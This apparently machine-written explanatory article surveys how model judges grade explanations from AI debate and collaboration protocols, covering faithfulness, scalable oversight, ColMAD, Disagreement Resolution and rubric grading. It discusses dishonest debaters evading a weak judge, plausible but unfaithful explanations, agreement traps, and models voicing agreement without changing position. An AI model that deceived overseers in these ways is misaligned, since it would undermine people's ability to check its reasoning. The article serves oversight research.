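# How model judges grade the faithfulness of explanations from AI debate and collaboration

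## Explanations, judges and three meanings of faithfulness

Language models now often check the work of other language models. A check usually produces a verdict, such as "this answer contains an error", and an explanation giving the reasons for it. Several models may debate the answer or examine it together before one of them decides. A correct verdict can rest on wrong reasons, so some researchers use another model to grade the explanation as well. They often call the property they want to measure "faithfulness", but other researchers use that word for quite different things.

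Suppose a user asks a model for a maths word problem whose solution uses only whole numbers. The model writes, "Ana cuts 12 metres of ribbon into 8 equal pieces. How long is each piece?" Its solution correctly divides 12 by 8 to get 3/2 metres, but the fraction breaks the user's instruction. Two other models review the answer, and both return the verdict "error". The first gives the fraction as its reason. The second objects that the problem never mentions what Ana wants the ribbon for, which is true but wasn't required by the instructions. Both reviewers get full marks if they are scored on their verdicts, but only the first passes if they are scored on their explanations. This difference matters when someone uses the review to correct the problem, because following the first explanation leads them to change 12 metres to 16, which makes the problem valid, while following the second leads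 them to add a purpose for the ribbon and leave the fraction in place.

The ribbon problem is invented, but the rule it breaks comes from ReaLMistake, a benchmark that Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. It holds 900 answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, each labelled by an expert as containing an error or not, with a written explanation of any error. In one case GPT-4 had to write a problem that involved relative speed on a circular track and a rounding step, with several kinds of numbers in the solution. It asked how far a runner, Marla, goes in 2.5 hours if she completes 32 laps an hour on a 400-metre track. Its answer, 32 kilometres, is correct. The expert still marked an error, because the problem involved no relative speed or rounding and the solution had no number with two decimal places.

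Kamoi and colleagues asked five models to look for errors in this answer. Three found none. A later version of GPT-4 returned "error" and pointed to the missing rounding, but overlooked the other two faults. Llama 2 70B also returned "error", but only because it multiplied 12.8 kilometres per hour by 2.5 hours, got 3.2 kilometres instead of 32, and "corrected" an answer that was right. Both verdicts match the expert's label, although the benchmark's own commentary lists Llama 2's as wrong, which seems to be a mistake. The researchers also read 20 outputs per task from each of five models. The open-source models often gave wrong reasons even when their verdicts were correct, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did better. All these models date from early 2024 or before, so the frequencies can't be applied to current systems.

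### A language model as a judge

A language model acts as a judge when someone prompts it to evaluate a piece of text. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge's inputs and outputs. The judge receives an item to evaluate, a criterion, and sometimes a reference, which is an example of a good item. It may see one item at a time or compare several. It returns a score, a label or a ranking, and it can add its own explanation or suggestions for improvement. For the ribbon problem, the item would be a reviewer's explanation, the criterion would be whether it names the real error, and the reference would be a human expert's sentence, "The solution contains a fraction."

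Model judges are attractive mostly because they save time. The 14 experts who annotated ReaLMistake spent about 90 hours on the work, roughly six minutes a case, while a model can read a case in seconds. To discuss whether models judge well, Chehbouni and colleagues borrow the terms "reliability" and "validity" from the social sciences. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result reflects the concept that the researchers set out to measure. A judge that passed every explanation containing the word "fraction" would be perfectly reliable but not valid, because it would pass "the solution correctly avoids fractions" without checking whether that explanation was faithful.

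Validity depends on having settled on a concept first, which is why the several meanings of faithfulness cause more than verbal trouble.

### Debate and scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods by which people supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains the need for it using tasks of increasing difficulty. For some tasks, such as labelling a picture, a person can show the machine what to do. For others, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success. For harder tasks still, the person cannot judge the result, because the answer may have a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might have flaws too.

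They proposed having two AI systems debate a question. Both systems see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which the three authors openly present as an empirical claim.

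Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing to add that could change the human's mind. The full reason for the best answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one branch. That branch is evidence about the rest of the tree only if both players chose their moves well.

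A result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, suggests how much a weak judge might gain. Irving and colleagues replace the human by a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the size of the question q. The first debater wins if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1,$$

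that is, if it has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, it has a further statement, and so on until H accepts. With perfect players and enough turns, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains every problem the judge could solve alone and every problem where it could check a solution handed to it.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality.

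Human judges don't behave like polynomial-time programs, and real debaters play imperfectly. The only experiment in the 2018 debate paper used a judge that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists two open questions: whether lying is still harder than telling the truth when statements are not easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) also points out a gap in the original theory, which assumes that an honest debater can simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps.

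In the original scheme, the arguments are mainly a training tool. After training, the systems can state their answers without debating. Other researchers also want the arguments to show people why an answer is correct. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hoped that whenever people rely on an answer, it rests on a context where a human "fully understood why that answer is correct". On that view, a debate that ends in the right verdict but leaves its reader with the wrong reason has partly failed.

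### Who decides and who grades

A debate can therefore have two different readers, both often called "judge". The debate judge reads the question and the arguments and gives the verdict. The grader scores the reasons afterwards.

A debate judge and a grader work with different information. A debate judge has to find the right answer without being told it. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) prompts its debate judge to weigh both sides, summarise the key evidence and choose the answer most likely to be correct. A grader can be given the expert's account of the error, and then only has to decide whether an explanation makes the same point. In the ribbon case, a debate judge has to work out whether anything is wrong with Ana's problem, whereas a grader with the expert's account has already been told about the fraction.

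A debate judge also writes reasons for its decision, and those reasons can be graded. Chen and colleagues report scores for these explanations in competitive and collaborative debates, alongside scores for the verdicts. The same model can judge a debate and later grade explanations, but doing one well is weak evidence that it will do the other well.

### Three things "faithfulness" can mean

Faithfulness to correct reasoning is agreement between an explanation and the reasons that settle the question. The explanation that names the fraction is faithful in this sense. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) uses the word in roughly this way for step-by-step reasoning, and requires that each step follow from what came before and that no essential step be missing. The Marla case has an example of each failure. Llama 2's false multiplication is an invalid step, while GPT-4's explanation is correct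 in what it says but leaves out two of the three faults.

An explanation is faithful to the source if it agrees with the evidence supplied with the question. Kamoi and colleagues apply a strict version of this standard, which they call "context-faithfulness", to answers in general. It requires an answer to respect the supplied text, take all of it into account, and use no outside knowledge where the instructions forbid it.

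Faithfulness to the model's own process means that an explanation agrees with what caused the model's answer. Researchers in explainability, which tries to make a model's decisions understandable to people, normally use "faithfulness" in this sense. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process.

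An explanation can have any of these qualities and lack another. The table shows four reviews of Ana's ribbon problem, all with the verdict "error", assuming that the real cause of each verdict is known.

| Explanation | Actual cause of the verdict | Agrees with correct reasoning | Agrees with the source | Agrees with the model's process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3/2 is a fraction" | The fraction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
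| "3/2 is a fraction" | The order of options in the prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Ana's purpose is missing" | The missing purpose | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The solution divides by 6" | A misreading of 8 as 6 | No | No | Yes |

Results from Kamoi and colleagues make the second row plausible. They found that swapping the order in which a prompt listed the options "error" and "no error" changed the share of real errors that models caught. Averaged over 12 models, the change was 16 percentage points with one wording and 27 with another, though it varied widely between models and was smaller for GPT-4 and Claude 3. Some of those verdicts must therefore have depended on the order of the options. An explanation that mentions only the fraction can be entirely correct about the maths problem and still omit part of what produced the verdict.

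Correct reasons can also lack support in the source. Suppose the question is whether a rugby player was born in Widnes, and the supplied article doesn't mention his birthplace. A model that learned the fact from its training data can give the correct reason for "yes" without any support from the article. If the question is instead whether the article supports the claim, the same reason is both incorrect and unsupported, because the answer depends on what the article says.

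### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg wrote mainly to separate faithfulness, in the process sense, from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. One of their examples is a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will sound right to human readers but need not reflect how the system reached its decision. They consider the danger greatest when there are legal consequences. A court that sees a prediction about reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be in the worst position, because it believes it knows the grounds for the prediction.

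Plausibility doesn't guarantee correctness either. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model was right. An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights misrepresent what the system relied on. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats usefulness as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

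Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor human-made correct answers, because people cannot see what influenced the model and a correct answer shows only what should have influenced it. Their argument rules out comparing an explanation with an expert's account of the error. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar warning against confusing faithfulness with correct argumentation for the task. Jacovi and Goldberg are right about faithfulness as they use the word. But somebody who wants to know what is wrong with an answer needs to check for correct argumentation, and an expert's account is a reasonable standard for that.

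From here on, "faithfulness" without a qualifier means agreement with correct reasoning. This is practical to grade because it requires only the text of the explanation, not access to the inner workings of the model that wrote it. But because the grade doesn't reflect those workings, a high score is a poor basis for predicting the model's next verdict. A reviewer that names the fraction but chose its verdict because of the order of the options may miss the next fraction if that order is reversed.

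## How debating and collaborating models produce explanations

In the ribbon example, the two reviewers worked alone and each wrote one explanation. When models read and answer each other, a grader can choose from more texts, including first answers, arguments, concessions and the debate judge's reasons. The protocol determines which of these texts exist and what each model was supposed to achieve by writing them.

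Researchers use the word "debate" for different protocols. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates debates held before a judge from discussions in which models compare answers and then vote. Motger, Oriol and colleagues reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) and found no accepted definition. Only some researchers require the models to agree by the end, and only some include a judge. The most common design ends with a vote, which decides the answer but gives no reasons for it. This lack of reasons has attracted little attention because most work on debate scores only the final answer, as *The Confident Liar* (2026) points out.

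### Competitive debate

In Irving and colleagues' game, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Later experiments often assign the answers instead. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a long science-fiction story and a question about it with one correct and one incorrect answer. They told each model which answer to defend. The judge, either a model or a person, saw the question but not the story.

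The debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters read the transcript so far and wrote their next arguments at the same time, in at most 150 words. Each could first reason in a scratchpad hidden from the opponent and the judge. When a debater quoted the story, a program marked the quotation as verified if it directly matched the text. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations. This check exposes invented quotations, but it doesn't test whether a real quotation supports the debater's argument.

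*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the text of a competitive debate about a number puzzle. The puzzle was to make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once, and the models debated which of several intermediate results is correct. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the answer is 3/7, which Claude Sonnet 4 defended. GPT-4o defended 6, arguing that 3 + 3 = 6 avoids awkward fractions and that 3 × 7 + 3 makes 24. Claude replied that this calculation uses only three of the four numbers, but GPT-4o repeated it in the last round and claimed that it used all four. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose 3/7 and gave the missing number as a reason.

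A grader could score the debaters' arguments as well as the judge's explanation, but the judge's explanation is fairer to compare with a reference explanation because only the judge was asked to find the correct answer. When two debaters defend different answers, at least one has to argue for something false, so a low score for that argument doesn't mean the debate failed.

### Consensus-seeking debate

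For consensus-seeking debate, Chen and colleagues follow *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of a model, or several different models, first answer the question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and revises its own, repeating this for several rounds to reach a common answer. No model is assigned a side to defend, and there is no judge.

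According to the conference version of that paper, even copies of one model began with a range of answers but almost always converged on a single, more accurate one. Facts the copies disagreed about tended to drop out of the final text. This makes sense in a factual summary, where a doubtful claim is better left out, but it is riskier when models are looking for an error, because an objection that only one of them raised may be right.

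A line or two of the prompt determines how much explanation a grader has to read. *When Debate Helps* (2026) contains two versions of the prompt. In the standard version, a model must compare its solution with the others, revise it if necessary and return "only your final solution" in the required format. If that format is a single letter or number, the grader has no explanation to grade. In the other version, the model must first write a short verification note on the most important agreement or disagreement that affects correctness, and then give its answer. A grader can compare this note with a reference explanation, but the note has to cover only one point, and some answers have several faults. GPT-4's problem about Marla the runner had three, so even a note that followed the prompt exactly would probably have been incomplete.

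A revised explanation may also depend little on the discussion before it. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares unguided debate among copies of one model with having each copy reconsider its answer alone, and finds that reconsidering alone worked better on hard maths problems and multiple-choice questions.

### Collaborative debate

Chen and colleagues designed Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate (ColMAD), a protocol that lets models disagree without competing. Two models first review the answer separately, and each gives an explanation and a verdict. If the verdicts match, ColMAD returns the shared verdict and stops. If they differ, the models exchange arguments for a set number of rounds, and in each round each model is prompted to find what the other has missed.

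In each turn, the prompt requires the debater to pick two to four checks that would settle the question and apply them to both sides. The debater quotes the requirements its claims rely on, and a program looks for an exact match, as in competitive debate. It states the strongest correct point on the other side and either adopts it or explains its limits. It then names one way its own argument might fail and gives a verdict with a confidence score from 0 to 1. After the last round, a debate judge reads the transcript and decides.

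Suppose one reviewer of Ana's ribbon problem objects to the fraction and the other finds no error. They could check whether every number in the solution is whole, quoting the user's instruction as evidence. The solution fails that check, so the second reviewer can concede. The transcript then contains the fault, the instruction it violates and the concession, and a grader can compare all three with the expert's account.

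In the original ribbon example, however, both reviewers returned "error", but for different reasons. Because the verdicts match, ColMAD would skip the debate, so nothing would compare the two reasons and no judge would write its own explanation. The debate therefore doesn't help when models reach the same correct verdict but one has the wrong reason. To notice this, a grader would have to score the two first explanations separately.

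### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang and colleagues' protocol, Disagreement Resolution, lets the models change sides. It borrows from human mediation, particularly a technique called Double Crux. A crux is the disputed premise, inference or sub-question on which a disagreement depends. In the number puzzle, the crux is whether GPT-4o uses all four numbers to reach 24.

Two models, which Jiang and colleagues call consultants, each answer a multiple-choice question and list four or five reasoning steps. If their answers differ, each consultant reads the other's answer and steps, lists every concrete conflict with its own, and records whether it, the other model or neither has the stronger argument on each. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other one, rewrites its reasoning in four to six steps, and reports low, medium or high confidence. The exchange stops when the answers match or after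 five turns. A weaker model then acts as debate judge. It reads the final positions, is told whether the consultants agree, and either confirms their answer or overrules it with a short justification.

This protocol leaves the most orderly record of those described here. A grader could see which conflict a model conceded, check whether that conflict was central to the disagreement, and compare the model's reasoning before and after the concession. But the protocol's stopping rule, like ColMAD's, depends only on the answers, so the exchange ends when two consultants pick the same option, even if their reasons are incompatible.

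### A theory of the debaters' incentives

Chen and colleagues explain the differences between competitive, consensus-seeking and collaborative debate with a mathematical model in which the judge weighs evidence perfectly. Let $Y$ be 1 if the answer under review contains an error and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi$ be the probability of an error before anyone has looked. The judge first reads the debaters' initial explanations, $X_0$, and forms a belief that the model expresses as log odds:

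$$\Lambda_0 = \log\frac{p(X_0 \mid Y=1)}{p(X_0 \mid Y=0)} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

A positive number favours "error" and a negative one favours "no error". A message $m_i$ from debater $i$ then adds its own log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that message is when there is an error and when there isn't:

$$\ell_i = \log\frac{p(m_i \mid Y=1, X_0)}{p(m_i \mid Y=0, X_0)}.$$

If an undecided judge receives a message that the debater sends three times as often when there is an error as when there isn't, the odds of an error become 3 to 1. If the debater would send the message equally often whether or not there is an error, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the judge's belief doesn't change, however well the message is written. The model adds the two debaters' contributions, which is correct only if their messages are independent given $Y$ and $X_0$. This independence is doubtful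 when the debaters are replying to each other.

The Bayes risk, $R(X_0)$, is the lowest error rate a judge can achieve from $X_0$ alone. A protocol's risk is the judge's error rate when the debaters are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could raise its payoff by changing only its own messages. A game may have several equilibria, so the definition also needs a rule for choosing one.

| Protocol | A debater's payoff | Equilibrium that counts | Symbol for the risk |
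|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | Probability that the judge picks its answer | Worst for the judge | $V_{\text{cop}}$ |
| Consensus-seeking | Probability that the debaters' answers match | Best for the judge | $V_{\text{cos}}$ |
| Collaborative | Information that its message adds about $Y$ | Best for the judge | $V_{\text{col}}$ |

The argument about competitive debate comes from the study of cheap talk, which Crawford and Sobel analysed in 1982. In cheap-talk games, sending a message doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. A competitive debater's payoff depends on the verdict, not the truth, and the verdict depends only on what the judge reads. A message that works well when there is an error therefore works equally well when there isn't. So there is always a "babbling equilibrium", in which the debaters behave the same way in both cases and their messages carry no information about $Y$.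 In this equilibrium, no judge can achieve a risk below $R(X_0)$. In any equilibrium, a judge can keep the risk from exceeding $R(X_0)$ by ignoring the transcript. The risk of competitive debate in the worst equilibrium is therefore exactly $R(X_0)$, the same as without a debate.

In consensus-seeking debate, the model assumes that the judge receives only the part of the transcript $M$ on which both debaters agree, written $\Phi_\cap(M)$. Cutting material out of a transcript cannot add information, so

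$$R(X_0, \Phi_\cap(M)) \geq R(X_0, M).$$

The judge does worse if the missing disagreements would sometimes have reversed the verdict. If one reviewer objects to the fraction in Ana's solution and the other accepts it, they may still agree that 12 divided by 8 is 3/2. A judge who reads only what they agree on learns that the arithmetic is right, but not that one reviewer objected to the fraction.

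In collaborative debate, the judge sees the whole transcript and each debater's payoff is the amount by which its message reduces uncertainty about $Y$, given everything already said. Chen and colleagues conclude that the three risks stand in this order:

$$V_{\text{col}} \leq V_{\text{cos}} \leq R(X_0) = V_{\text{cop}}.$$

### Problems with the ordering

Much of this result comes from the choice of equilibrium, shown in the table's second-to-last column. The definition assigns competitive debate the risk of its worst equilibrium and the other two protocols the risk of their best. If competitive debate also had an informative equilibrium and the definition used that one, its risk could fall below $R(X_0)$ too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the competitive result is a worst-case statement and that informative equilibria can occur, but in their appendix they interpret it as showing that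 "opposed incentives destroy information", which is a stronger claim than they prove.

Collaborative debate might still do better than other protocols if each were judged by the risk of its worst equilibrium. A debater whose payoff is the information it gives the judge gains by revealing anything new it knows, so two such debaters wouldn't settle into babbling while either still had something to reveal. But this result depends entirely on the assumed payoff, and the theory leaves open how to obtain debaters that have it.

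The proofs have two smaller gaps. To rank collaborative debate above consensus-seeking debate, Chen and colleagues compare the full and shortened versions of the same transcript, although debaters with different aims would presumably write different transcripts. They also state that collaboration is strictly better whenever the messages carry any information about $Y$, but informative messages don't always make the judge more accurate. Suppose the judge assigns a 90% probability to an error, and the debate raises this to 95% half the time and lowers it to 85% the other half. The judge's verdict is still "error" in every case, and it is wrong 10% of the time, as before.

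The theory also can't explain why a judge can do worse with a debate than without one, because it assumes a perfect judge, which would ignore a bad transcript. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to real judges, which can be misled by false evidence and overconfident claims. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

The models in ColMAD don't receive the payoffs in the table. They are only prompted to seek the truth together, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and the paper suggests training models to add information as a next step. In the same prompt, each debater is "assigned to defend" one answer while another defends the alternative, and the judge's prompt describes the participants as arguing over the correct answer. ColMAD is thus closer to competitive debate than the theory suggests. It differs mainly in instructing debaters to check both sides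 and concede correct points. Collaborative debate produced better verdicts than competitive debate in Chen and colleagues' tests, but this result is evidence for the instructions, not for the equilibrium argument.

The most important limit for explanations is that $Y$ records only whether a problem has an error, not which error it is. Suppose a reviewer complains about missing background mainly when a problem has some other fault. Its complaint about the purpose of Ana's ribbon would then be useful evidence of an error, and the collaborative payoff would reward it even though its stated reason is wrong. In earlier theoretical work, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) similarly defines debate error as the distance between the debate's outcome and the true answer, without measuring the quality of the arguments.

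### Do competitive messages carry information?

Debaters' arguments helped judges find the right answer in at least one setting. Khan and colleagues found that model judges who couldn't read the story they were asked about chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without help. Human judges reached 88%, compared with 60%. Judges did better still when the debaters were more persuasive, which would be unlikely if the arguments carried no information about the right answer.

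That setting suits debate well because the debaters had read a story that the judge had not, and only quotations that appear in the story can be marked as verified. A debater with the correct answer may therefore have better evidence to show. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds that debaters used more evidence from the text as training made them stronger, although explicit refutation did not yet seem to influence the judge.

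Jiang and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the judge saw the same question as the consultants but was much less capable. They took questions from three difficult benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam (more than 100 subjects). The models all dated from 2024 or 2025. GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking as consultants, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B took turns as judge. The researchers kept only the 620 cases in which the two consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. In the competitive version, each consultant defended its own first answer for five rounds.

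They also tried "double consultancy", in which the judge reads arguments that both consultants wrote without seeing each other's. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the benchmarks and judges.

| Consultants | Judge alone | Better consultant alone | Double consultancy | Competitive debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
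| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Overall | 19.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

One of the two proposed answers was always right, so choosing between them at random would score 50%. Judges averaged 49.2% with competitive debate, compared with 19.6% unaided. On average, then, the arguments didn't help these judges choose between the two answers, which is roughly the result babbling would produce. Scores ranged from 69.2% in one condition to 32.6% in another. Where the judge scored well below 50%, the arguments led it towards the wrong answer.

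Disagreement Resolution scored 12.9 points higher than debate overall and won in 10 of the 12 combinations of consultants, judge and benchmark. It still won in 11 of 12 after the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each consultant was right about half the time, so its advantage didn't depend on one consultant being stronger. But in a comparison across three levels of judge ability, Disagreement Resolution was 6.3 points better only with the weakest judges, while debate was about 3 points better with the others.

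It is less clear that the judge contributed anything. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% score therefore mostly measures how often the consultants reached the right answer. Always trusting the better consultant would have scored slightly higher, at 64.6%, but a user would need to know in advance which consultant was better.

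### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A consultant that starts with the right answer may give it up and join the other in supporting a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. It appears to have been common when GPT-4o and Claude discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude's first answer was right in 63.6% of these cases, but the judge's answer after Disagreement Resolution was right in about 38%. Because the judge almost always followed the consultants, Claude must have abandoned at least a third of its correct answers.

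An agreement trap is a particular problem for an overseer because the only correct explanation disappears from the final positions. The judge sees two models agreeing and two sets of reasons for the same mistake, whereas in a competitive debate one model still defends the right answer at the end, even if the judge isn't convinced. A grader could still find the abandoned explanation by reading the whole transcript.

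Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow their instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate and Disagreement Resolution are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. The comparison seems too generous to Disagreement Resolution. A dishonest consultant in a debate faces an opponent who keeps objecting, but in Disagreement Resolution it can end the objections by persuading the opponent to switch. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for systems that might lie, so results from cooperative models don't show that Disagreement Resolution could replace debate for such systems.

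Their theoretical guarantee is also weak for the models they tested. It relies on a calibration score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and whether its chosen answer was right, where lower is better. The proof gives a probability of at least $1 - 8\beta$ that both consultants end on the right answer, where $\beta$ is the worse of their two scores at the end of the exchange. This bound drops to zero when $\beta$ reaches 0.125, so it guarantees nothing from that point on. The reported scores, weighted by how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer, average between about 0.24 and 0.27 for all four consultants, so the bound does not explain the protocol's measured success.

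Jiang and colleagues scored the judge's answers, the consultants' confidence and how often the consultants agreed. They did not score the explanations, although the protocol produces reasoning steps and lists of conflicts that would be easy to grade. Some of the 62.1% may be correct options that the models chose for bad reasons, and the experiment provides no way to count them.

### When models say they agree

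Both ColMAD and Disagreement Resolution instruct models to concede good points, so a grader may find many concessions in their transcripts, but a model that concedes a point may not have changed its position. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, studied this with groups of two or three models that discussed 50 opinion questions on political and social issues. On each turn, the model's prompt included an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to test the other's position severely, or no instruction about tone. The model wrote a reply, labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and restated its own answer and reasons.

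The tone of the prompt had a large effect on how often the models said they strongly agreed, but they rarely changed their answers. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. In two-member debates, models switched to another option in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns, and across all groups 92.2% to 96.6% of final options were the same as the first ones. Qian also secretly instructed some models to oppose the message they had received. The models they replied to changed their option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in debates without this instruction.

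After meeting disagreement, models that reported strong agreement with the objection switched options in 55% to 100% of cases, although each group had only 16 to 20 such turns. Explicit agreement after an objection may therefore be a better sign of a real change than general politeness, but interpreting it requires accounting for the prompt's tone.

The stability Qian found doesn't hold in every debate. In Disagreement Resolution, GPT-4o adopted the other consultant's answer in about 86% of its recorded moves, and many of those moves were mistakes. Those questions had correct answers, and the researchers chose them because the consultants disagreed. In Qian's debates, the models already agreed strongly with most of what they read when the prompt didn't specify a tone, so they often had little reason to switch.

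Models can change their reasons without changing their answers. In one exchange, two models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling, both completely disagreed with the statement that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its explanation but kept its answer. Qian also measured how strongly Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling endorsed their own earlier statements. After a peer had pushed back, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons, while Inkling's usually stayed the same. Recording only the chosen options would have missed these changes.

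## How a model judge turns an explanation into a score

To compare protocols on their explanations as well as their answers, researchers have to score each explanation. They mostly use one of four grading designs, which differ in how much information the grader gets with the explanation.

| Design | What the grader receives with the explanation | What it decides | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
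| Reference matching | The answer under review and a reference explanation | Whether both explanations name the same error | Yes or no |
| Rubric | The answer under review and written criteria | How well the explanation meets the criteria | A number, such as 1 to 5 |
| Step checking | The answer under review and a division of the explanation into steps | Whether each step is correct and follows from earlier ones | A mark for each step |
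| Claim rating | The source text and a list of the explanation's claims | Whether the source supports or contradicts each claim | A label for each claim |

A program then has to read the grader's output, and some models don't format it reliably. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges and kept the 30 that produced valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, in at least 90% of responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes omitted closing brackets, so they adapted their program to tolerate this.

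### Matching a reference explanation

If the expert's sentence about Ana's ribbon problem is "The solution contains a fraction", then "Three halves isn't a whole number" should pass, even though the two sentences share no important word. A complaint that the problem leaves out the ribbon's purpose should fail.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) has a model judge compare two answers, one with a planted error, and give its reasons. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is given the question, both answers, the type of error and those reasons. It must return 1 if the reasons point out the specific error, and 0 if they only state that the other answer is better or name a different error. These rules leave some cases open, such as "Something is wrong with the numbers", which is more specific than general praise for the other answer but doesn't identify the error. Without a rule or an example for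 such cases, the grader has to set its own threshold.

This design typically fails when the reference is incomplete. Suppose the user had also asked for a problem that takes two steps to solve, and the expert overlooked this. A reviewer who objects that Ana's problem takes only one division has found a real error, but the grader will reject the explanation because it doesn't match the reference. Planting the error reduces this risk because the researchers know what they changed, but the answer may already have had other faults.

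A reference answer is also much less useful here than a reference explanation. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), the grader, OpenAI's o3, receives the correct answer to a clinical question and looks for faults in the models' reasoning. An answer such as a diagnosis narrows down what the reasoning should contain, but in error detection the correct answer is only "error", which gives the grader no hint about the fraction.

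### Scoring on a rubric

Graders can work without a reference if they have criteria to apply. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of this design to summaries and dialogue. Its prompt describes the task and defines a criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. The model uses this prompt to write its own evaluation steps, such as identifying an article's main points and then looking for them in the summary. The researchers add these steps to the prompt, and the model fills in a form with only a score.

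Simply taking the number that the model printed caused two problems. On some tasks, one number, such as 3, dominated the scores. The models also usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals, so many texts tied. Liu and colleagues therefore used the probability $p(s)$ that the model assigned to each possible score $s$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_s p(s) \times s.$$

Suppose the criterion for the ribbon problem is "The explanation identifies and justifies a real error". For the explanation that names the fraction, the grader gives scores of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The weighted score is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2. For a vaguer explanation, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the weighted score is 3.8. Both explanations would have received a 4 if the grader had printed its most likely score.

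GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores for each text and used their frequencies instead. An average of 20 whole numbers can change in steps of 0.05, much finer than steps of 1. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the same rule to a scale from 0 to 100. If the grader gives 30 a probability of 60% and 40 a probability of 40%, the score is 34.

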